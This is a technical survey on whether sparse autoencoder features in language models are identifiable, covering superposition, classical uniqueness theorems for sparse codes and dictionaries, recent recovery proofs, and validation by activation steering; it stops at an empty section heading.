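# Identifiability of Sparse Dictionary Features and Their Validation by Activation Steering

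## Sparse autoencoders, steering, and what identifiability means

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one. It is meant to split that activity into parts that a person can recognise, such as one for the Golden Gate Bridge and another for security vulnerabilities in computer code. Each part has a direction in the larger network's internal space. In steering, a researcher pushes the network along that direction and watches the output. If the text turns to bridges, there is some reason to think that the label "Golden Gate Bridge" fits. Before steering, there is the question of whether the directions are identifiable, an older term from statistics meaning that the data determine them. If they are not, the same method, run again on the same data, could return a different set that fits just as well.

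### Activations and directions

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a list of numbers for each token, called the activation. In Pythia-160M, a small open model common in this research, the list has 768 numbers. (In an image model, the unit is a patch of the picture instead of a token.) In a transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, each layer takes the activation as input and adds its output to it. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write the activation at a given depth as the token's initial encoding plus everything the layers so far have added. Geometrically, a list of 768 numbers is an arrow in a space of 768 dimensions.

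According to the linear representation hypothesis, a network stores a concept as a direction in its activation space. If so, the length of an activation along that direction measures how strongly the concept is present, and adding more of the direction should shift the network's behaviour towards the concept. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) separates a strong version, in which all features are directions, from a weak version, in which some are. The strong version has known counterexamples, such as the circle on which some language models arrange the days of the week. The weak version claims so little that it is hard to refute but also hard to rely on, because each success is evidence about only one concept at one layer of one model.

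The accuracy of a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads off a direction, also depends on how the researcher defines the concept. Lee and colleagues recount an experiment by Nanda and colleagues on a model trained to continue games of Othello. Linear probes could tell black stones from white ones only 62–75% of the time, but accuracy rose to 99% when the researchers relabelled the same stones as "mine" and "yours". Barez and colleagues treat the hypothesis as a useful approximation that holds in some settings, which seems about right.

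### Superposition

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) addresses why a single neuron (one coordinate) often responds to several unrelated concepts instead of corresponding to one clean feature. A possible explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network represents more features than it has dimensions and so has to use directions that are not all at right angles.

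Three features on a flat sheet of paper show how this can work. Three arrows of length 1 cannot all be perpendicular in a plane, and the most even arrangement puts them 120 degrees apart:

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

If only feature 1 is present, at strength 1, the activation is d₁, and its lengths along the three arrows are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. Discarding the negative readings leaves feature 1 at the correct strength. If features 1 and 2 are present together, each at strength 1, the activation is d₁ + d₂ and the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1. Discarding the negative reading then leaves the right features, but at half their strength. If all three are present, the arrows cancel and the activation is zero, the same as when no feature is present. The scheme therefore works only when features seldom occur together, which is what "sparse" means here.

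Elhage and colleagues saw this trade-off when they trained small networks to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were nearly always present, the network kept only the two most important. When they were rare enough, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon, despite the interference between them. For large language models, superposition remains a hypothesis. Barez and colleagues point to a result by Lecomte and colleagues in which neurons respond to several concepts even though there are enough neurons for each concept to have its own, so the existence of such neurons does not by itself prove superposition.

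### The sparse autoencoder

If an activation is a sum of a few directions from a long list, one can try to work backwards to the list. Sparse dictionary learning is the general name for this: find a dictionary D and, for each activation x, a code z with few non-zero entries such that x ≈ Dz. Classical algorithms search for the code of each activation separately, and that becomes too slow at the scale of language models. A sparse autoencoder replaces the search with an encoder that computes the code in one step. In the form that Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, give, it reads:

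z = s(W(x − b))

x̂ = Dz + b′

W is the encoder matrix, with one row per latent; b and b′ are learned offsets; and s is a function that sets most entries to zero. D has one column per latent, called its atom, and x̂ is the reconstruction. Training adjusts W, D, b and b′ to make the reconstruction loss ‖x − x̂‖² small. For the 768-dimensional activations of Pythia-160M, Nelson and colleagues used 4,096 atoms and allowed 40 non-zero latents at a time.

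Sparsity can come from a penalty. In that design, s is usually the ReLU function, max(0, u), which turns negative values into zero, and the training loss includes an L1 penalty, λ‖z‖₁, which is a constant times the sum of the latents' absolute values. Penalizing the number of non-zero latents would be more direct, but that number has zero slope almost everywhere, so gradient descent can't use it. The L1 penalty grows with the size of each latent, so it makes the values too small even when the feature is clearly present. Halving every latent and doubling every atom would also halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction, so designers usually fix the length of each atom at 1.

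TopK, the main alternative, keeps the k largest values and sets all others to zero. *k-Sparse Autoencoders* (2013) describes an early version. TopK avoids the shrinkage because it needs no penalty, but it requires choosing k.

Each latent therefore has two directions. Its row of W determines when it switches on, and its atom is what it contributes to the reconstruction. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) calls the first a "detector" and the second a "writer". Many older autoencoders used a single matrix for both. *Switched linear encoding with rectified linear autoencoders* (2013) notes that this forces the dictionary to take values useful for both jobs.

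If features were at right angles, tying would do no harm, because the best detector of a feature would be the feature's own direction. When features overlap, tying makes detection less accurate. Suppose d₁ = (1, 0) and d₂ = (0.6, 0.8). A detector that points along d₁ gives 0.6 when only feature 2 is present, which is a false alarm. The detector (1, −0.75) gives 1 for feature 1 and exactly 0 for feature 2, but it no longer points along d₁. Its cosine similarity with d₁, the usual measure of agreement, is 0.8, where 1 means the same direction, 0 means right angles and −1 means opposite directions.

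Trained autoencoders show gaps of this size and larger. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports a mean cosine of 0.57 between detector and writer, with lower values for atoms that have close neighbours, as expected from the argument. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) reports a mean of about 0.8 for autoencoders on Gemma-2-9B, falling to about 0.55 in early layers, and clearly lower values for Llama-3.1-8B. So "the direction of a feature" is ambiguous unless one specifies the detector or the writer.

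### Steering

Write h for the activation of the running model at some layer, d for a direction and α for a strength. Steering replaces

h with h + αd

and lets the remaining layers carry on from there. With a sparse autoencoder, d is normally the atom. This is because raising one latent by α changes the reconstruction by exactly α times its atom, whatever the other latents are doing.

The best-known example of steering comes from Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic, who in 2024 found a latent in Claude 3 Sonnet that was active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. When they increased its activation, the model tended to write about the bridge. Researchers differ in where they intervene, what operation they use and how strongly they apply it, and the outcome can depend on those choices.

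Under superposition, steering with an entirely correct direction may still have some off-target effect, simply because the feature directions are not orthogonal. In the three-arrow picture, adding one unit of d₁ raises the reading of feature 1 by 1 and lowers the other two readings by 0.5 each. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) lists orthogonality as the property that would let one feature change without affecting the others, and adds that it is rarely perfect in practice.

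### What identifiability means

Suppose a scale shows only the combined weight of two parcels. Repeated weighings can make the total more precise, but they can't show how much each parcel weighs, so the individual weights are not identifiable. *A general theory of identification* (2020) traces the term to the economist Koopmans, who in 1949 distinguished errors caused by having too few observations from limits that remain "even from an infinite number of observations".

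Without a sparsity requirement, an autoencoder's reconstructions don't determine its dictionary. For any invertible matrix R with one row and column per latent, Dz = (DR⁻¹)(Rz), so the dictionary DR⁻¹ with the codes Rz reconstructs every activation exactly as well as the original pair. There are infinitely many such matrices. Sparsity rules out most of these alternatives, because a generic R turns a code with 40 non-zero entries into one with thousands. Whether it rules out enough of them to identify the dictionary depends on the dictionary and the codes, and uniqueness theorems state the conditions.

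Some of these matrices survive any sparsity requirement, and nobody minds:

- Order. Latent 7 and latent 12 can trade places, along with their atoms.
- Scale. An atom can double in length if its latent halves. Fixing atoms at length 1 removes this freedom.
- Sign. Where codes may be negative, an atom and its latent can both flip. ReLU rules this out, at a price: as Nelson and colleagues note, autoencoders with non-negative codes often end up holding both an atom and its near-opposite.

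These are harmless for reconstruction, but anyone steering has to keep track of the last two, since adding a flipped atom with a positive α pushes away from the concept. More generally, a claim that features are identifiable is incomplete until it specifies which differences do not count. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) similarly describes the linear representation hypothesis as a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they treat as the same.

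### Structural and statistical identifiability

In *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026) distinguish two properties that earlier work had mostly treated as one. A method is structurally identifiable if what it learns matches the hidden factors that generated the data, up to the harmless ambiguities and perhaps a small error ε. It is statistically identifiable if independent training runs match one another in the same sense. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* applies its definition to both the atoms and the codes of a sparse autoencoder. Given two training runs, a single reordering, with sign flips, must bring the second run's atoms close to the first run's and also bring its codes close to the first run's on almost every activation.

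To find the reordering in practice, researchers compute the cosine similarity between every atom of one run and every atom of the other. They then find the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity, usually with the Hungarian algorithm, and report the average cosine over the pairs. A cosine of 0.6 is far above chance but still a poor match, since it corresponds to an angle of 53 degrees. By comparison, for a random direction in 768 dimensions, the best match among 4,096 other random directions has a cosine of only about 0.13.

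Structural identifiability implies statistical identifiability. If two runs each recover features within ε of the true ones, their features lie within 2ε of each other once matched in order and sign. The constant changes if rescaling is allowed. Comparing runs is therefore a usable test, because if two runs disagree badly, at least one has missed the true features.

Agreement between runs proves much less. If two true features always occur together at equal strength, the activations contain only their sum. One atom along the sum reconstructs the pair perfectly, incurs a smaller L1 penalty than two atoms would, and takes up one place under TopK instead of two. Every run will therefore learn this atom, and the runs will agree completely even though it matches neither feature.

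On a real model, researchers can measure only agreement between runs. Nobody has a list of the true features of Pythia-160M or knows whether such a list exists, so checking structural identifiability directly requires synthetic data with features the researcher planted. Without such a list, steering is appealing in large part because it seems to offer a check against the model itself.

### Three claims about one feature

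When somebody says that an autoencoder has found "the Golden Gate Bridge feature", the sentence bundles together three claims that can fail separately.

The direction claim is that the atom points along the true feature. The detection claim is that the encoder's latent is non-zero when the concept is present and zero otherwise. A correct atom does not guarantee correct detection. In the earlier example, the detector along d₁ had exactly the right direction and still gave a false alarm for feature 2. Nelson and colleagues also prove, in the autoencoder paper, that two encoders can share one dictionary and reconstruct the same activations equally well while assigning them different codes.

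The effect claim is that adding the atom changes the output of the network the autoencoder was trained on, in the way the label predicts. This is separate from detection, because a network can carry information that its later layers never use. Lee and colleagues also list "a linear probe can measure the concept" and "a steering vector can modify it" as different hypotheses. They credit Park and colleagues with a proof that connects the two, but the proof covers only a model's last layer, and most steering is applied at earlier layers.

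The effect claim also doesn't establish the direction claim. Steering along an atom with a cosine of 0.6 to the true feature moves the activation 0.6α along that feature, which may be enough to change the output, and 0.8α perpendicular to it. A network may also represent one concept in several places. Barez and colleagues make this point about refusal, the tendency of a chatbot to turn down a request. Researchers have found a single direction that steers models towards or away from refusing, but other structures that matter just as much may remain unidentified.

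## When a sparse code and its dictionary are unique

Researchers in signal processing proved most of the uniqueness theorems for sparse codes years before anyone trained a sparse autoencoder on a language model. In the easier version of the problem, the dictionary D is known and only the code z of an activation x is unknown. When D has more atoms than dimensions, infinitely many codes satisfy x = Dz, and ideally only one of them is sparse. In the harder version, which an autoencoder has to solve, D is unknown too.

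### A known dictionary

The spark of a dictionary is the smallest number of its atoms that are linearly dependent, meaning that some combination of them, with no coefficient equal to zero, adds up to zero. Bruckstein, Donoho and Elad (2009), in *From Sparse Solutions of Systems of Equations to Sparse Modeling of Signals*, review the classical results, which start from a simple guarantee. If a code has k non-zero entries and

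k < spark(D)/2

then no other code with k or fewer non-zero entries gives the same activation.

To prove this, suppose two different codes z and z′, each with at most k non-zero entries, both give x. Then D(z − z′) = 0, so the atoms on which the codes differ are linearly dependent, and there must be at least spark(D) of them. But the codes can differ in at most 2k places, so they can't both give x if 2k is smaller than spark(D).

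Any n + 1 vectors in n dimensions are linearly dependent, so the spark is at most n + 1. A dictionary of random atoms reaches this maximum with probability 1. In 768 dimensions, such a dictionary has a spark of 769, so every code with up to 384 non-zero entries is unique.

The spark guarantee has limited practical use. Computing the spark means searching through subsets of atoms, which is infeasible for a large dictionary. The spark also doesn't measure how close atoms are to being dependent, so two atoms a tenth of a degree apart count as independent even though a little noise would make them impossible to tell apart. Learned atoms are also not random, and small sets of them may be linearly dependent. If the atom for "animal" lay in the plane of the atoms for "dog" and "cat", for example, the spark would be at most 3 and the guarantee would cover only k = 1.

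Coherence, usually written μ, is much easier to compute. It is the largest absolute cosine similarity between two different atoms. Take p atoms of length 1. Each has an overlap of 1 with itself and of at most μ with each of the others, so if (p − 1)μ is below 1, the self-overlap outweighs the rest and the p atoms are independent. A dependent set therefore needs at least 1 + 1/μ atoms, which gives a second guarantee:

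k < (1 + 1/μ)/2

Early results of this kind covered only dictionaries made of two bases, such as spikes and sine waves. *Optimally sparse representation in general (nonorthogonal) dictionaries via ℓ1 minimization* (Donoho and Elad, 2003) extended them to general dictionaries.

The coherence guarantee is weaker than the spark guarantee, but Bruckstein and colleagues show that two practical methods always find the sparsest code below the coherence limit. Orthogonal matching pursuit adds one atom at a time, choosing whichever reduces the remaining error most. Basis pursuit looks for the code with the smallest L1 norm. Finding the sparsest code is NP-hard in general, so no fast method is likely to work for every dictionary.

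The restricted isometry property deals with near-dependence directly. A dictionary has it at sparsity s, with constant δ, if

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

for every z with at most s non-zero entries. In words, any s atoms behave almost as if they were at right angles. For codes with k non-zero entries, the relevant case is s = 2k, because the difference of two such codes has at most 2k. If δ is below 1, the left-hand inequality makes D(z − z′) non-zero whenever the codes differ, so the code is unique.

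The same inequality covers noise. If z and z′ both reconstruct x to within an error ε, then D(z − z′) has length at most 2ε, and so

‖z − z′‖ ≤ 2ε/√(1 − δ)

Donoho, Elad and Temlyakov (2006), in *Stable Recovery of Sparse Overcomplete Representations in the Presence of Noise*, observe that the problem is unstable in general, so small errors can produce large differences between codes. They find that it becomes stable, with small errors producing only small differences, when the codes are sparse enough and the dictionary has a favourable structure.

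Checking the property exactly is infeasible because there are about 3 × 10⁹⁶ ways to choose 40 atoms from 4,096. Nelson and colleagues instead check an approximate version, and only on combinations of atoms that occur in their autoencoders' codes.

### Three arrows in a plane

In the superposition example, any two of the three arrows are linearly independent, but all three together are dependent because d₁ + d₂ + d₃ = 0, so the spark is 3. The coherence is 0.5, and 1 + 1/0.5 is also 3. Both guarantees therefore cover k = 1 but no larger k.

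With signed codes, uniqueness really does fail at k = 2. Because the three arrows cancel, subtracting the same number from every entry of a code leaves the activation unchanged:

2d₁ + d₂ = d₁ − d₃ = −d₂ − 2d₃

These are three different codes, each with two non-zero entries, for one activation. Nothing in the activation favours any of them.

If codes must be non-negative, only the first is allowed. Every activation in the plane likewise has exactly one non-negative code with at most two non-zero entries. Its codes differ from one another by a constant added to all three entries, and exactly one choice of constant makes the smallest entry zero.

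The sign restriction in a ReLU autoencoder can thus make a code unique where the classical theorems, which allow both signs, offer no guarantee. A dictionary that contains an atom and its exact opposite is an extreme case. Its coherence is 1, so neither guarantee covers even k = 1. But a non-negative code that uses both atoms is never the sparsest, because the two partly cancel. For such dictionaries, high coherence is a poor indicator of whether the codes are ambiguous.

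### 4,096 atoms in 768 dimensions

The second test case has the size of the autoencoders that Nelson and colleagues trained on Pythia-160M. However carefully someone arranges m atoms in n dimensions, with m larger than n, the coherence cannot fall below the Welch bound:

μ ≥ √((m − n)/(n(m − 1)))

For m = 4,096 and n = 768, this lower bound on coherence is about 0.033. Putting the unrounded value into the coherence guarantee gives k < 15.9, so the guarantee covers even the best conceivable dictionary of this size only up to k = 15. The autoencoders use k = 40. In a random dictionary, the closest of the 8.4 million pairs of atoms typically has a cosine of about 0.19, which lowers the limit to k = 3.

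Codes with 40 non-zero entries may still be unique, because the coherence condition is sufficient but not necessary. The condition is pessimistic because it allows for every overlap being as large as the largest and all of them adding in the same direction. In a random dictionary of this size, a typical overlap is only about 0.036, with a random sign. If 39 other atoms are active at strength 1, they typically disturb the reading of a fortieth by about 0.036 × √39, or 0.23, whereas the coherence condition allows for a worst case of 39 × 0.19, or 7.4.

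Experiments also suggest that uniqueness extends well past k = 15 for typical data. Nelson and colleagues generated noiseless data from random dictionaries of this size, with 40 active features at a time. When they trained their most elaborate encoder in separate runs, 99.7% of the latents used by either run were used by both. That would be hard to explain if many different codes fitted the data equally well. Random atoms are a favorable assumption, though, and the atoms of a language model may lie closer together.

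### An unknown dictionary

When the dictionary is also unknown, identifying it requires many activations. If each activation contained one feature, all of them would lie on lines through the origin, one line per atom, and a researcher could recover the dictionary by finding the lines. With two features at a time, each activation lies in a plane spanned by two atoms. A researcher can identify a plane from enough activations in it, and two planes that share one atom intersect along that atom's line.

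The theorems have the same two requirements for any k. Each support (the set of latents that are non-zero in a code) must have enough activations to determine the subspace its atoms span, and there must be enough different supports for the intersections of these subspaces to isolate every atom.

Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein (2006), in *On the uniqueness of overcomplete dictionaries*, proved the first general theorem of this type for overcomplete dictionaries. Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, list its conditions. The dictionary's spark must exceed 2k, every possible support of size k must occur in at least k + 1 activations, and the activations must have no accidental linear dependencies. The theorem assumes that any alternative dictionary and its codes also meet these conditions, so it does not rule out an alternative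 that fits the data but violates them.

Hillar and Sommer removed this requirement by allowing the alternative to be any dictionary with the same number of atoms, provided its codes have at most k non-zero entries. The proof uses the pigeonhole principle. If there are C possible supports and each has kC activations, then at least k of the activations from any one original support must share a support in the alternative dictionary. Those k activations span the original subspace, so the alternative dictionary has a support that spans the same subspace. A lemma then shows that if all the subspaces match, the atoms match too, up to order and scale.

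They also show that k + 1 random activations per support are enough, with probability 1, for any one dictionary whose spark exceeds 2k. The larger number gives a single set of codes that works for every such dictionary.

*Exact Recovery of Sparsely-Used Dictionaries* (Spielman, Wang and Wright, 2012) proves that far less data is enough when the dictionary is square, with n atoms in n dimensions, and the sparse codes are random. On the order of n log n samples then determine the codes, and a polynomial-time algorithm recovers both the dictionary and the codes if the codes are sparse enough. But a square dictionary has no superposition, so these results don't cover the case for which people build sparse autoencoders.

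### Fewer supports, extra atoms and noise

A language model will never produce all 3 × 10⁹⁶ combinations of 40 features, many of which would make no sense. In *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation*, Garfinkle and Hillar (2016) show that far fewer supports can be enough to guarantee uniqueness. Their main condition is that, for each feature, no other feature appears in all the supports that contain it. They also require every feature to appear in the same number of supports.

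Their neatest construction puts the features in a square grid and treats each row and each column as a support. With 4,096 features, the grid has 64 rows and 64 columns, so k = 64 and there are 128 supports. Each feature is the only one shared by its row and its column, so these supports are enough to isolate every feature.

The dictionary's spark no longer has to exceed 2k either, as long as the combinations of features that would make the code ambiguous never occur. Garfinkle and Hillar give an example with five perpendicular atoms and a sixth equal to the sum of the first, third and fifth. This dictionary fails the old condition for k = 2, because atom 1 plus atom 3 equals atom 6 minus atom 5. But if the six features are arranged in a circle and only neighbours ever occur together, features 1 and 3 never do, and the data still determine the dictionary.

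The number of activations required is still very large, because each support requires many of them. The table shows how many activations suffice for m features when k are active at a time.

| Result | Supports that must occur | Activations, m = 10, k = 2 | Activations, m = 4,096, k = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aharon and colleagues | all | 135 | 1.3 × 10⁹⁸ |
| Hillar and Sommer, random codes, one dictionary | all | 135 | 1.3 × 10⁹⁸ |
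| Hillar and Sommer, one set of codes for every dictionary | all | 4,050 | 4 × 10¹⁹⁴ |
| Garfinkle and Hillar | m of them | 460 | 5 × 10¹⁰¹ |

Nelson and colleagues trained their language-model autoencoders on 512 million activations, and the sample sizes in the theorems are some 90 orders of magnitude larger. These sample sizes are again sufficient, but nobody thinks they are necessary. In simulations on small cases, Garfinkle and Hillar found that recovery became nearly certain once the data passed a small fraction of the theoretical requirement.

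Some evidence also comes from natural data, with no planted dictionary. Hillar and Sommer describe an experiment on 16-by-16-pixel patches of natural images, compressed to half their dimensions with a random matrix. Dictionary learning on the compressed data found atoms that looked like noise, but when the experimenters correlated the codes with the original patches, the familiar dictionary of small edge-like patterns reappeared. The method had recovered the codes despite the atoms' appearance, which is a reason not to judge a dictionary by whether its atoms look meaningful.

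Garfinkle and Hillar's theorem also covers a wrong guess at the number of features, which matters because nobody knows the number for a language model. In the grid example, a learned dictionary can miss at most one true feature for each surplus atom, so a dictionary with 4,196 atoms must contain at least 3,996 of the 4,096 true features, up to noise. The guarantee disappears when the dictionary is twice the true size. A dictionary with too few atoms cannot reconstruct the data within the theorem's error tolerance, so the theorem gives no information about what its atoms represent.

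With noise, if the reconstruction error is small enough, the error in each recovered atom is at most a constant times the reconstruction error. The constant depends on the dictionary and the codes, and in general it cannot be computed efficiently.

### Local results for L1 minimisation

All these theorems are global, meaning that they compare the true dictionary with every alternative, and they measure sparsity by counting non-zero entries. Training with an L1 penalty minimises a different quantity and moves in small steps. Other researchers have therefore studied whether the true dictionary is at least a local minimum of the L1 objective, so that no small change to it lowers the loss. Gribonval and Schnass derived conditions for this in 2010 for dictionaries with as many atoms as dimensions, and Wu and Yu later studied the same question under an assumed process for generating the data. Schnass's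 *On the Identifiability of Overcomplete Dictionaries via the Minimisation Principle Underlying K-SVD* analyses the objective of K-SVD, a widely used dictionary-learning algorithm. It assumes that the coefficients are distributed symmetrically around zero, whereas the codes of a ReLU autoencoder are never negative.

*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) adapts the approach of Gribonval and Schnass to overcomplete dictionaries with non-negative codes and an L1 penalty, and derives a necessary condition on how features may occur together. For two features, the condition depends on the values feature 2 takes when feature 1 is off. Each value is rescaled by subtracting feature 2's overall mean and dividing by the distance from that mean to feature 2's lowest value, so that "off" becomes −1. The negative of the cosine between the two atoms must lie between the smallest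 and largest rescaled values.

Sparse, independent features easily satisfy the condition. While feature 1 is off, feature 2 still ranges from −1 to well above 1, which covers every possible cosine. Two features that are never off together can violate the condition, because the values of one while the other is off then start above −1. In that case, the condition rules out atoms that point in nearly the same direction. High correlation alone doesn't violate the condition, as long as each feature still reaches both ends of its range in some activations where the other is off.

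Hierarchical features are a worse case. Suppose "dog" is never active without "animal". Then "dog" is off whenever "animal" is off, so the list contains only −1, and the condition holds only if the two atoms coincide. As with features that always occur together, using one atom along the sum gives every activation about a dog a code with a smaller L1 norm. If the true atoms are at right angles and both features have strength 1, the L1 norm is √2 instead of 2, and the code needs one non-zero entry instead of two.

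The hierarchy also violates Garfinkle and Hillar's requirement, because every support that contains "dog" contains "animal" too. Such hierarchies are common among concepts in language, so this is probably the most serious mismatch between the theorems and the data.

### Why training can still miss a unique solution

Hillar and Sommer conclude that any sparse method that succeeds in reconstructing the data recovers the true dictionary and codes, but they don't establish when a method will succeed. Learning the dictionary and codes together is a non-convex problem, so training can end in a poor local minimum even if the global minimum is unique. The local theorems don't rule this out. If the true dictionary is a local minimum, training that gets close to it would stay there, but training may not get close, and there may be a lower minimum elsewhere.

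A sparse autoencoder's encoder can also fail to find a unique code. With the three arrows, the unique non-negative code of d₁ + d₂ is (1, 1, 0), but the simple readout from the superposition example halves both nonzero values.

Reconstruction error also limits how precisely the code is determined. The standard TopK autoencoder that Nelson and colleagues trained on Pythia-160M had a mean squared error of 0.166 on activations scaled to length 1, so a typical residual had a length of about 0.4. With a residual this large, the noise bound from the restricted isometry property allows two codes that fit equally well to differ by up to 0.8, nearly the length of the codes themselves, even when δ has its ideal value of 0.

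## What has been proved about sparse autoencoders

The uniqueness theorems describe the best dictionary and codes that any method could find, but a sparse autoencoder has to compute each code in one step, and its training may not reach the best solution. Since 2025, several papers have proved results about autoencoders themselves. (The stability theorems of Nelson and colleagues address a separate question, whether training runs agree.) Most of the papers assume that each activation is x = D\*z\*, where the columns of D\* are the true features and z\* is a sparse, non-negative true code. They differ in how sparse z\* must be, what the encoder can do, and whether they describe the lowest point of the loss or the point that training reaches.

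### Features that occur one at a time

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, analyse about the simplest architecture possible. It has no biases and uses one matrix for both the encoder and the decoder:

z = ReLU(Wx)

x̂ = Wᵀz

The loss is the reconstruction error, with no L1 penalty. Each true feature is zero with probability S, independently of the others. The main theorem assumes the limit S → 1, in which almost every non-zero activation contains exactly one feature, and that the cosine between any two features is zero or negative. Under these conditions, W = D\*ᵀ minimises the loss and recovers the true codes, so each latent's detector and atom both point along a true feature.

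For the proof, suppose only feature 1 is present, at strength 1, so that the activation is d₁. Detector 1 reads 1. Every other detector gives its cosine with d₁, which is zero or negative, and ReLU turns it into 0. The decoder then returns exactly d₁. The same holds for every other feature, so the loss on one-feature activations is zero and no other W can do better. As S approaches 1, activations with two or more features become too rare to matter.

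Neither condition looks realistic for a language model. If 4,096 features occurred independently, 40 at a time on average, fewer than one activation in 10¹⁵ would contain exactly one feature. The condition on cosines also limits the number of features, because n dimensions have room for at most 2n directions with no positive cosine between any two. The 768-dimensional activations of Pythia-160M could therefore hold at most 1,536 features. Cui and colleagues' synthetic test exceeded this limit, with 200 features in 20 dimensions. The average number of true features per latent still fell as the data became sparser, which the theory predicts.

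When atoms have small positive cosines with each other, this encoder fails even if only one feature is active. In a random dictionary of 4,096 atoms in 768 dimensions, about half of the wrong detectors give a small positive output, and the decoder adds their atoms to the reconstruction. The reconstruction then contains the feature at about 3.7 times its true strength, along with other errors.

Cui and colleagues also claim that D\*ᵀ is the only minimiser, up to order, when there are as many latents as features. Their proof covers only two perpendicular features in two dimensions, and the claim is false in general. One counterexample has four features in a plane, pointing north, east, south and west, and four latents turned 45 degrees from them. A north-pointing activation of length 1 then activates the northeast and northwest latents at 0.71 each, and their atoms, weighted by these values,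 add up to the original activation. The loss is still zero, but no latent matches a feature. An L1 penalty or TopK with k = 1 would rule out this solution because it uses two latents where the true code uses one, but this loss does not penalise the extra latent.

For any data, a ReLU autoencoder with at least two latents per dimension can reconstruct every activation perfectly by using one latent for the positive direction of each coordinate axis and another for the negative direction. An autoencoder with 4,096 latents for 768 dimensions meets this condition, so ReLU alone does not ensure the sparsity needed for identification.

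### Whether extreme sparsity is necessary

The first version of the paper, from June 2025, described its conditions as necessary as well as sufficient and offered counterexamples in support. In one of them, the encoder fails to recover the code only if TopK keeps a single value. This example has three features in a plane, d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1) and d₃ = (0, −1), and the code (1, 1, 0). The encoder's readings are (1, 1, −1), which ReLU turns into the correct code. The code (0, 1, 1) would have been a valid counterexample even without TopK, because features 2 and 3 cancel and leave an activation of zero.

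The later version, published at a 2026 machine-learning conference, drops the claim of necessity and replaces the counterexamples with two sound examples. With the same three features, the autoencoder recovers the code (0.5, 1.0, 0.8) as (0.5, 0.2, 0), so the strongest feature no longer has the largest latent. Cui and colleagues call this "feature shrinking". The reconstruction is perfect, and the encoder is hardly the cause of the error, because feature strengths of (0.5, 0.2, 0) would produce the same activation.

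The other example, feature vanishing, uses three arrows 120 degrees apart. The encoder recovers the code (0.7, 0.5, 0.3) as (0.3, 0, 0). The error is partly due to the encoder, because a better one could have found (0.4, 0.2, 0), the sparsest non-negative code for this activation.

Extreme sparsity is necessary for recovery only if recovery fails for all data that violate it. Even if the counterexamples were valid, they would show only that recovery fails for some such data, which makes the theorem false without the condition. Suppose that d₂ and d₃ never occur together but feature 1 is active half the time. Many activations then contain two features, but the same encoder still recovers every code.

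Cui and colleagues assume that features occur independently, which rules out data in which opposed features never occur together. As in Garfinkle and Hillar's theorem, recovery depends on which features occur together, and the number active at once is only a rough guide to that. The paper's conclusion still describes full separation as "mathematically impossible under realistic sparsity", which is defensible only if features are independent and "full" means recovering every code exactly.

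The proposed remedy lowers the weight in the loss of coordinates where many features overlap. It raised the auto-interpretability score by an average of 3.8 percentage points across the 12 layers of Pythia-160M. This score measures how well a language model can use a written description of a latent to predict when the latent is active. A latent can be easy to describe without matching a true feature, so the gain is only weak evidence that the remedy improves recovery of true features.

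### Adjusting the bias during training

A negative bias would remove the small false activations that cause the encoder's errors on a random dictionary. The closest two atoms in that dictionary have a cosine of about 0.19, so with a bias of −0.2, only the correct latent responds to a single feature of strength 1. Its value drops to 0.8, and multiplying by 1.25 restores it to 1.

Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, study an architecture that can do this. Leaving out an offset that centres the data, it reads:

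x̂ = Σ aₘwₘφ(wₘ·x + bₘ)

Each latent m uses the same direction wₘ for detection and writing, but has its own bias bₘ and output scale aₘ. The function φ is ReLU or a similar function. The training method, called bias adaptation, adjusts each bias during training instead of adding an L1 penalty or fixing k, so that each latent is rarely active but never permanently off.

Chen and colleagues model each activation as an exact non-negative combination of at most s features, and they allow more features than dimensions. The number of features is unknown, which complicates the definition of recovery. Replacing one true feature with two identical atoms and dividing its occurrences between them changes neither the reconstructions nor the number of active latents. The data therefore can't rule out this kind of feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary spreads one feature over several atoms.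 So they aim to identify the smallest set of features, under conditions that limit how often features occur together and how much their directions overlap.

They also prove that a simplified version of their algorithm recovers all the true features when the data come from their model. This is a stronger kind of result than Cui and colleagues' theorem because it describes where training ends, not only where the loss is lowest. The proof considers a network wide enough that, for each feature, some latent starts slightly closer to it than the rest by chance, then tracks their alignment through each training step.

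A rough calculation shows why a high threshold helps. Suppose again that 40 features are active at strength 1 in 768 dimensions. Interference then gives a random direction a reading of typical size 0.23, and the closest of 4,096 random latents has a cosine of about 0.13 with a given feature. If the bias keeps this latent off until its reading exceeds 0.69, three times the typical size, activations with the feature switch it on five to six times as often as activations without it. Training pulls the latent towards the activations that switch it on, so its cosine with the feature rises and this ratio is higher at the next step.

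Chen and colleagues report that, on the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B, an extended version of the method matched TopK's trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction error and learned features that were more consistent across runs. The proof doesn't cover that version, or activations that only approximately fit the model it assumes.

They describe their guarantee as the first for a sparse-autoencoder training algorithm. That claim depends on reading "sparse autoencoder" narrowly, since *Autoencoders Learn Generative Linear Models* (2018) had already proved convergence rates for gradient descent on autoencoders with shared weights, and sparse coding was one of its data models. The choice of activation function and bias was important in that work too.

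### Zero loss without the true features

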